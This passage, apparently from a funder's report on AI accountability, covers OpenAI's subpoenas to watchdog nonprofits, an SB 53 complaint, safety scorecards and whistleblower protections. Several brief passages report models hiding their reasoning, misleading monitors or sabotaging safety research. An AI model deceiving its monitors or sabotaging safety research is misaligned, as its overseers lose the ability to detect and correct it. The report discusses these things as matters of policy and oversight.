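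The Midas Project also organised an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and wanted a structure in which investors could hold ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to allow it.

On 19 August 2025, a man came to Johnston's home with legal papers while Johnston was travelling. OpenAI then emailed him two 15-page subpoenas for documents, one for the organisation and one for Johnston himself (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI wanted to know whether Elon Musk had funded the group. It also wanted a list of all other donors, with dates and amounts, and every document and communication about OpenAI's governance and structure. Full compliance would have given OpenAI confidential conversations with its own former employees.

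Johnston said he wouldn't have minded being asked about Musk. The Midas Project's tax filing showed that it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, so any funding from Musk would have been small. Johnston found a lawyer and learned that he didn't have to produce everything. By October, when Field wrote about the case, he had avoided doing so.

When Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. According to Futurism, he said news coverage of the case had put them off. If so, the publicity that won him sympathy also made his organisation harder to insure. The evidence for these refusals is Johnston's own account, but an insurer would have good reason to avoid a client with almost no income and a very rich legal opponent.

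### OpenAI's explanation, and the court's response

OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its litigation with Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing developer. Musk had sued to stop the restructuring and led a $97.4 billion bid to buy the company. OpenAI countersued, and Malay Mail (2025) reported that a federal judge ruled in August 2025 that Musk had to face its claims. OpenAI suspected that Musk, or possibly Meta, was behind some of the groups campaigning against the restructuring.

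Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly explained the reasoning behind the subpoenas. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, had filed a brief in the Musk case opposing the restructuring, so Kwon considered it fair to ask about its funding and its part in the dispute. He said the other groups had also opposed the restructuring and could in theory have Musk's backing. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also said OpenAI wasn't suing Encode and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Kwon regarded the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

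Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, argued more broadly that the public should know who pays for such campaigns. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes her as saying that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their money. She wanted to know whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors. That is a reasonable question for any watchdog, and a funder should want the answer too. Ray Seilie, a litigator, pointed out that OpenAI could have required Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, to answer questions under oath for a day. He thought OpenAI's decision to ask only for documents suggested that it was sincerely looking for links to Musk.

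This explanation fits the questions about money better than it fits the others. Encode had helped write SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, and OpenAI asked for all of Encode's communications about the bill. OpenAI also reportedly asked another nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for documents on two other California bills. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to align it with other standards. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's communications about a state law for a lawsuit about Musk.

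Some of OpenAI's suspicions about links to Musk were also weak. It saw a possible link in the fact that the chair of one subpoenaed group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Ekō, a consumer campaign group, had already told OpenAI that small online donations supplied over 70% of its income, and it had campaigned against Musk the same year.

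NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. Their ability to cope varied. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that contesting such a subpoena could cost as much as complying with it. He said that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but wrote that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

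The court objected to the scope of OpenAI's requests, but more narrowly than some critics have suggested. A judge had let OpenAI seek documents about Musk's bid, but said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. (Discovery is the stage before a trial when each side can demand evidence.) OpenAI's lawyers replied that their requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years". On 29 August, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery on the bid and on any part Meta had played in it, at least for the time being. The decision covered only one subject in the lawsuit, and the judge did not find that OpenAI had set out to intimidate nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, received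 another subpoena on 2 October.

PBS reports that a jury later threw out Musk's lawsuit, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) refers to OpenAI's trial victory. The verdict shows that OpenAI had a defence worth making, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI needed a one-person nonprofit's correspondence for that defence.

A funder can budget for the consequences of OpenAI's actions without proving what it intended. A developer with a plausible legal reason can place a serious burden on a small critic, and a critic without an organisation may give up. In 2026 Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political experience, proposed two ballot measures that would have created state watchdogs for AI companies. OpenAI looked into him, found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and asked the state's political ethics commission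 to investigate his connections. Oldham said that he and his stepsister weren't close and that he had written the measures with help from chatbots. He withdrew them, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic had also opposed the measures. The family tie may well have been a coincidence, but a funder would have wanted to know about it before OpenAI found it.

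### What scrutiny has changed

A developer is very unlikely to do this work itself, so p in the earlier formula is close to zero and a grant adds nearly all of V. That helps only if V is large, and there is little evidence on whether it is.

The clearest effect is small. In 2026, Johnston found that Build American AI, the sister organisation of the industry-backed political fund Leading the Future, was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. The reply referred directly to the article that exposed the practice, so there is little doubt that the article led to the break. But the strategy apparently did not change, as Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes further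 covert campaigning that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later linked to Build American AI.

The restructuring is much harder to assess. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, saying it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Midas Project's *The OpenAI Files* came out a month later, too late to influence that decision. Other groups, including a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation, were already campaigning, so public pressure in general may have helped. In October 2025, the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead after obtaining commitments on safety and governance. By then they had heard from dozens of organisations and their own lawyers had been negotiating for months, so no one can separate out the effect of a single report or letter.

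The outcome also fell short of what critics had wanted. The San Francisco Foundation had asked for independent oversight of the nonprofit's assets, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the resulting OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company.

The effects of formal complaints could be easier to trace, because a regulator either acts or doesn't. The first test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring, at that rating, extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have them.

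OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Calvin said he had read the documents and found no ambiguity.

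California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it is unknown whether the complaint had any legal effect. The complaint did lead to an admission that matters for other safety plans. If a developer can write an unclear commitment and explain it on the day it releases a model, making the commitment legally binding achieves little. A watchdog might do more good by finding unclear wording before a release and asking the company in writing what it means.

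A funder should ask a watchdog to write down its requests, with dates, before the developer responds. Suppose a group asks a developer in March to publish the rules for its safety committee, and the developer does so in June. The case that the request influenced the developer is strong if nobody else had asked and the developer published exactly what the group wanted, but weak if a new law required publication from July.

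### Company scorecards

Scorecards are meant to influence companies by comparing them. The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index since December 2024. Its staff gather evidence on several dozen indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and a panel of outside experts awards letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, was mostly the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, who chose and weighted the criteria and scored the companies himself.

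A single author can apply the same standard to every company and correct a mistake the same day, but readers have to accept his judgement of what matters. A panel depends less on one person's views, which is important for the Index because the Institute also campaigns for restrictions on the companies it grades. But experts may disagree about what a C means, and averaging their grades can hide the disagreement.

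AI Lab Watch needed little beyond one researcher's time. The Index needs staff, reviewers and new editions, so it probably costs several times as much. Any scorecard becomes misleading if nobody updates it, because developers change their policies from month to month. A grant that pays only for the launch is therefore a poor use of money.

It is hard to name a company that changed a practice because of a low grade. At first, scorecards will most likely lead companies to publish more documents, since graders can easily count published policies. A developer with a detailed safety plan that it ignores may then score better than one with a short plan that it follows. Scorecards would be more useful if they graded what a company has promised separately from what it has done. Grading what it has done would require the kind of checking that The Midas Project attempted with GPT-5.3-Codex.

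### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) pressed the US Congress for binding rules. It wanted mandatory private audits of the most advanced models and a small government office that could block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. In 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that CAIP would have to close within 30 days without them. CAIP did not receive the money it needed and closed.

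In under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff, organised 20 events and wrote a complete model law. Green-Lowe reports that three congressional offices accepted its suggested changes to their bills. None of the three bills passed, which he attributes to an unusually unproductive Congress. He declined to name the offices because doing so would break a Washington convention, so a funder could not easily check whether they had accepted the changes, which were CAIP's most important results.

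One explanation for the closure is that CAIP made mistakes. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and most of them left soon after it made its first professional hires. For a time, Green-Lowe managed the organisation, served as its legislative director and wrote its fundraising applications. People close to the organisation say that it then hired too quickly, put some staff in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about strategy.

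The other explanation is that funders were too reluctant to pay for advocacy. They worried that a clumsy group could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that would be hard to repeal. Some also thought that a weak advocate would use up the little time congressional staff have for the subject. One rough estimate from 2025 put direct advocacy at less than 3% of AI safety funding, although unreported grants could make the true share several times higher. Some critics suspect that funders were also cautious because they had invested in AI companies.

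Both explanations are probably true, but a general refusal to fund advocacy can't explain why CAIP closed while other groups survived. Funders supported other advocacy groups at the time, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP itself. CAIP's mistakes, however, were typical of a new organisation, and a funder who wanted an ambitious voice in Congress could have paid for experienced management instead of letting the group close. The industry had ample money for its own side of the argument, and Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million by late 2025.

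### What a watchdog needs

The Midas Project looked for insurance after the subpoena, when it was too late. A new watchdog should buy cover before its first critical report and check that the policy pays for responding to subpoenas, since some policies pay only when somebody sues. It also needs a legal reserve that it can't spend on anything else. Funders could share this cost through a joint defence fund, but a fund large enough for one case at a time would have run out when OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits within a few months.

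A watchdog should assume that a developer's lawyers may one day read its email, including correspondence with funders. It should get legal advice early on how to protect confidential sources and how long to keep records, because destroying documents once a lawsuit is likely can be a crime. It should also publish the names of its main donors, which would have answered O'Leary's most reasonable question.

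Before publication, someone other than the author should check every factual claim, and the company should then have a fixed time to reply. On the day Fortune published its GPT-5.3-Codex story, it moved OpenAI's denial higher and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation. A group with one employee and no insurance has much more to lose from an unfair headline than a newspaper does. The company's reply may also be informative, as OpenAI's remark about ambiguity was.

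Multi-year funding matters more here than in most research, because a complaint can outlast a one-year grant. The Packard Foundation's *The Project on Government Oversight* lists two grants to this watchdog of the US government that are a good model. The foundation gave it $900,000 over 36 months in 2023 and another $600,000 over 36 months in 2026. Both grants are for general support, so the watchdog can take a case in a new direction without asking the funder to approve a new project.

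American tax law limits how charities can spend such money. A 501(c)(3), the usual kind of charity, can publish research and report suspected violations to regulators without limit, but it can spend only part of its budget on lobbying on legislation, and it can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation such as CAIP can lobby freely, but its donors get no tax deduction and many foundations won't fund it. A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, though it can give general support to a charity that lobbies. A watchdog that mainly reads filings and lodges complaints should usually be a 501(c)(3), while one that mainly wants new laws needs to be a 501(c)(4) or have a sister organisation that is one.

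The following yearly budget is illustrative. It assumes a three-person 501(c)(3) in an American city with moderate costs.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Director | $130,000 |
| Lawyer or policy analyst | $110,000 |
| Researcher | $100,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | $85,000 |
| Outside fact-checking and legal review before publication | $45,000 |
| Office, travel and accounting | $40,000 |
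| Insurance | $20,000 |
| Court records, software and data security | $20,000 |
| Legal reserve | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$600,000** |

This comes to $200,000 per person, less than half of AVERI's planned figure. Three years would cost $1.8 million, including the $150,000 legal reserve. The funder should pay the whole reserve at the start, because a subpoena could arrive in the first year. The payments would then be $700,000 in the first year and $550,000 in each of the next two.

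If the watchdog chooses the law's fixed spending test, it can spend 20% of its first $500,000 in yearly spending on lobbying and 15% of the next $500,000. If it spends $550,000 a year, its lobbying limit is $107,500, and it can spend no more than a quarter of that urging the public to contact legislators. The full $107,500 would pay for most of the policy analyst's time while a single bill is pending, but not for 406 meetings in Congress.

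## Paying for support to whistleblowers

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's safety plan because both were public. Outsiders can't do this for a model that a developer uses only in-house, so they depend on the developer's employees to warn them. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports danger or misconduct to someone inside or outside the company who may be able to stop it.

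In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who feared that AI was advancing faster than people could control it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays their account of models that had hidden how they reached their answers or had misled the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Any employee considering speaking publicly should see a lawyer first, because American law offers little protection to people who raise such worries that way.

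Developers have good reason to run internal complaints channels, because they want to learn of problems before regulators do, but they have much less reason to pay for lawyers who advise employees on how to contact a regulator.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) explains that the terms would have barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

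In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Lawyers for the group also wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that OpenAI's agreements broke SEC rules. *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), credits this episode with ending such agreements at Anthropic as well.

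No charity could have insured everyone against these terms. Covering ten people with stakes the size of Kokotajlo's would have taken nearly $20 million. Hiring a lawyer to read the agreement before an employee signs it and sending a letter to the SEC cost a tiny fraction of that. Publicity also did much to counter the terms, but a funder can't count on it. The letter might also achieve less today. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, reports that the SEC now gives less priority to cases against companies that use contracts to discourage reports to it.

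### When a danger breaks no law

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects workers who report a breach of any law to the government or inside their company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the most important existing protection for the developers' staff. Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports a serious danger that no law forbids.

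Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose tests show that its new model can, with some manipulation, carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the tests. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal. If an employee gave the results to a government agency in confidence and the company fired her, she might have no remedy.

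The company might also sue the whistleblower. Federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. Illinois and New York protect workers who report certain public dangers even if no one has broken the law, but few frontier developers are headquartered there.

Under California's SB 53, a developer that ignores its own safety plan now breaks the law, so section 1102.5 should protect an employee who reports it. How much this helps depends on the plan's wording, which OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed about.

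### The new laws and the federal bill

SB 53 also has whistleblower rules. The table compares them with the EU's rules and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792/H.R.3460), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, with the EU's Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Still a bill |
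| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the gravest risks | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a link through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, and a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger |
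| Whom they can tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, responsible people in the company | The company, public authorities and, as a last resort, the public | The company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Main omissions | Most other staff, contractors, smaller dangers | Dangers that break no EU rule | Outside evaluators, breaches of state law, disclosures to the press |

SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee fears that a model could help someone kill 40 people, that danger falls below the threshold. The danger must also be of a certain kind, such as help with biological weapons.

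The European rules fit AI better because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce serious risks. Ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach. The EU AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025, and someone in San Francisco can use it too. But someone who works in California under a Californian contract would probably struggle to use European law to get her job back.

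The federal bill would fill the largest gap in American law. It would also override secrecy agreements, and an employee who proved retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses. The most serious is that a danger counts only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. A developer could point to almost any response, such as an internal review that changed nothing, and make the employee prove it was inadequate.

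Gitau and colleagues would also extend the bill to outside evaluators, who work for their own organisation rather than the developer. Extending it has become more urgent since OpenAI began signing agreements with embedded assessors. Under the bill as written, an assessor who saw a developer mislead a regulator would have no protection against that developer.

The bill is also unclear about whether back pay includes equity. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only her salary, double back pay for a year would roughly equal her normal yearly pay. If it counted equity too, she would get about twice as much. Ganz and Koch think existing case law favours the employee on this point, but she can't be sure a court would agree when she decides whether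 to speak.

Advocates wrote much of this analysis. Koch, who founded AIWI, wrote or co-wrote all three pieces, though their recommendations sometimes conflict. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed. In a guide published the same month, Ganz and Koch advise against asking for this protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

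By early November 2026 the bill had not passed. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley tried to speed it through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes that bill as still unresolved in mid-November. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse in early January, so Grassley might have to reintroduce his. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The whistleblower bill has sponsors from both parties, so this won't necessarily hurt its chances.

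Congress could also weaken SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. According to Lau and colleagues, one of the bill's authors is now working on a version that would override only weaker state laws. A funder who supports legal advice in 2027 should budget for updating that advice.

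### From first doubt to disclosure

An employee's costs build up gradually. For example, a safety researcher in California might suspect that her company's monitoring often misses a new model's attempts to hide what it is doing.

A potential whistleblower should talk to a lawyer before she complains to anyone. The lawyer can tell her whether SB 53 covers her job, whom she may tell and which documents she may keep. Even raising the matter with her manager could provoke retaliation, and she can't take back a conversation with a reporter. Ten hours of a specialist's time at $600 an hour would cost $6,000, which is a small sum for a funder, but she might hesitate to spend it when she has only a suspicion.

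Next she needs to know whether her concern is sound. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. She could ask how often a monitor can miss deception before its results become unreliable. She couldn't show the expert her company's test results, so the answer might be too general to settle the matter. Her lawyer could instead hire an expert, whose communications with the lawyer would normally fall under attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects legal advice from disclosure to an opponent.

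If she is still concerned, she will probably report it inside the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, notes that almost all of them tried an official channel before they went to the press. Reporting internally is free, but the company learns who is worried.

Anonymity may protect a whistleblower if her report must go further. She should use a personal device and keep company files off it unless her lawyer approves. Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, runs The Safe, a service that matches people with similar concerns so they can come forward together. A joint report is more convincing and makes it harder for the company to single anyone out.

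Whistleblowers face the largest costs if the company retaliates. AIWI's guide puts legal fees in such cases at $20,000 to $200,000 and estimates that whistleblowers' annual income falls by 7–10% on average. For the engineer on $557,000, that would be $39,000 to $56,000 a year. Foreign staff can also lose the visa that lets them stay in the country to fight the case.

Lawyers sometimes take whistleblower cases in return for 15–30% of whatever the government recovers. This works for fraud, where a successful case produces a fine or a repayment. A warning about a legal but dangerous model produces neither, so charitable money adds most when an employee gives that kind of warning. An employee who says that a company misled its shareholders about safety may not need charitable money, because the SEC can pay a reward from any large penalty. But these rewards have become less dependable. Debevoise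 reports that they fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

The following yearly budget for helping employees is illustrative. It excludes the cost of the service's own staff and assumes that 20 people ask for advice and three of them end up in expensive disputes.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Early legal advice for 20 people | $120,000 |
| Five technical reviews at $4,000 | $20,000 |
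| Three retaliation cases at $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Six months' salary, without equity, for two people | $280,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,020,000** |

In a year without retaliation, the service would spend only $140,000. A funder should let it keep the rest, because one developer can dismiss several people on the same day.

### What developers offer their own staff

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its agreements. Transformer says the policy is general and gives few specific guarantees, and notes that complaints go through the legal team, which also defends the company. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second large AI company to publish a policy. Alphabet and Meta did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish one.

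SB 53 now requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors every quarter. Ganz and Koch would go further and put the channel under the board's control, away from executives and their lawyers.

Outsiders would learn more from the results of whistleblowing policies than from the policies themselves. Koch wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happened to them. OpenAI had not agreed to do this when Transformer published its article. The figures would need careful interpretation, because a company that receives no reports may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them.

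Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could acquire a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. An employee who published details of a dangerous capability might also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. Confidential reports to a competent agency avoid most of these problems, which is a good reason for the limits in the federal bill. But confidential reporting only works if the agency has people who understand the reports.

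Companies also know things that a single employee doesn't. For example, another team may already have fixed the fault that worries her. Debevoise advises employers to explain such context to the person who complained and to investigate even vague or inflammatory complaints. A developer that did this well would give its staff less reason to take their concerns outside the company.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the three deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says an IT error let her open an executive's email and that she reported it within minutes.

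Wiblin notes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the three were given different reasons in simultaneous meetings, and that OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust without specifying it. Both Koch and Wiblin campaign for more pressure on developers, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But whoever is right, the case exposes a gap in whistleblower protection, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, even though evaluators now work inside the companies.

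### The support bodies

Four organisations offer most of the specialist help. AIWI's guide describes the three that give legal help and grants, as of November 2025.

| Body | What it offers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Referrals, Third Opinion, policy research | Sends people elsewhere for lawyers and grants |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Free legal advice, grants for outside lawyers and court costs | AI safety cases with American legal issues; no living costs |
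| Psst | Free legal advice, The Safe, help with living costs, security and mental health | Only limited money for outside lawyers |
| The Signals Network | Similar help, including outside lawyers; active since 2017 | Covers many industries; no long-term living costs |

The organizations complement one another. LASST might pay for the researcher's lawsuit while Psst helps with her rent. AIWI advises people to approach one organization first, because every extra person who knows about a case is a risk. A funder could therefore do more good by paying for a shared system for referring cases than by starting a fifth organization.

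The Global Technology Risk Foundation provides part of AIWI's own funding. AIWI's guide doesn't give the size of the three funds or the number of people they have helped, so a funder would have to ask each of them. The guide lists some well-known people the funds have supported, including Peiter Zatko of Twitter and Mark MacGann of Uber. These cases show experience with large technology companies, though not with frontier AI.

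Groups that support whistleblowers can face hostility themselves. Koch told Transformer that after AIWI asked employees of one AI company to support better reporting channels, the company, which he wouldn't name, sent AIWI a letter demanding that it stop. AIWI was prepared for this, but a newer group might not have been. The previous section's advice about insurance and legal reserves applies here too.

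### How often whistleblowers suffer, and what helps

Retaliation is common, but estimates of its frequency vary widely. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost much of their responsibility. These were unusually damaging cases, so the figure probably overstates the risk of retaliation for an ordinary internal complaint.

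In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, 79% of workers who had reported misconduct said they had experienced some form of retaliation in 2020, up from 44% in 2017. Such a large rise in three years suggests that the answers depend heavily on the questions or on conditions that year. Some whistleblowers keep their jobs. Shane Jones, an engineer who publicised harmful images from Microsoft's Copilot Designer, still worked for Microsoft when AIWI wrote its guide, and the company had blocked some of the prompts he complained about.

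It is often hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Good laws address this difficulty by requiring the employee to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway. California also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, so a lawyer can help a worker by making sure she records the date of her report.

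A whistleblower law may not help the first people who rely on it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, protected staff who reported fraud at listed companies. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who complained that the Department of Labor's narrow reading of the law led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary. The Supreme Court did not confirm until 2014 that the law also protected contractors' staff.

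SB 53 will probably raise similar questions, such as whether an engineer who sometimes runs safety tests counts as someone who manages risk. An engineer who brings a claim will care first about getting a settlement, which may be confidential and leave the question unresolved. A defence fund can offer to pay for an appeal, and a ruling in her favour would protect others too. The fund must leave the choice to her because she bears the risk of losing.

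Financial rewards seem to bring more whistleblowers forward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law often pays whistleblowers a share of recovered public money, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, and a large reward is a stronger inducement than free legal advice. There is much less evidence that advice or counselling alone changes what happens to whistleblowers. Paying for such support is a reasonable, low-cost bet for a funder, but it is unproven.

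### How support can fail

A support service can amplify a weak claim. If an engineer tells reporters that a model is out of control, and the company shows that it had already fixed the fault, the next engineer will find it harder to be taken seriously. The service should therefore insist on a technical check of the claim before it helps anyone go public. It should also be free to advise against disclosure without disappointing its funder.

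A support service can expose the person it is meant to protect. If only four people saw a test result, removing a name from the document won't hide the source for long. Developers search for the sources of leaks, and Wiblin mentions a report that the October firings at OpenAI began with such a search. A service should keep as few identifying records as possible, especially since OpenAI has already used subpoenas to seek a watchdog's contacts with former employees. Funders shouldn't ask for clients' names, because they too can leak them or be subpoenaed.

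A fund can also fail because nobody knows about it. An employee who doesn't know that free advice exists may sign an exit agreement the day they receive it. SB 53 requires developers to tell the relevant staff about their rights, but not to advertise outside lawyers. The service has to reach people through conferences, former colleagues and professional networks, ideally before they have anything to report. If a grant pays for lawyers but not for outreach, the lawyers may have little work.

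### Judging a service whose successes are secret

The best outcome may never become public. The researcher gets advice and reports the faulty monitor properly, and the company repairs it without punishing her. A funder who judges the service by counting news stories would miss this success and give the service a reason to push people towards journalists.

Awareness of support services is the easiest thing to measure. A funder could pay for an anonymous survey of 100 people at frontier developers about where they would go for confidential advice and whether they would trust the services they name. The next grant should go to outreach if only five can name a suitable service, but more advertising won't help if sixty can name one and few would trust it.

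With the service's agreement, the funder could also test its speed and quality by hiring someone to approach it with an invented concern. The tester would note how quickly a lawyer replies and whether anyone asks for unnecessary details. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires organisations to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An advice service should be much faster, because an employee may have only a few days to sign an exit agreement.

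The service can safely publish some figures if it combines them. For example, it would reveal little by stating that between 10 and 20 people sought advice this year, but could identify someone if it mentioned "one person at Anthropic in March". The useful totals are how many people got advice, how many then reported internally or to an authority, how many decided not to report, and how many later suffered retaliation. With so few cases, a change from two to four in a year means almost nothing.

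To review the service's work more closely, the funder and the service could agree on an experienced whistleblower lawyer from outside both organisations. She would read a sample of closed files, with the clients' consent and under terms that preserve privilege, and give the funder only her conclusions. She could check whether the advice was correct, whether the service tested weak claims before supporting them, and whether the clients would have found a lawyer without the service. The last check matters most for judging what the funding adds, because a service that mainly helps people with strong claims to SEC rewards may be doing work that commercial lawyers would have done anyway.

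From 2027, funders will also be able to compare a service's client numbers with an outside figure, because SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports the office has reviewed from developers' employees. If the state receives many reports while a service has hardly any clients, employees are finding help elsewhere or going without it, and the funder should find out which before renewing the grant.

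## Paying for research critical of scaling

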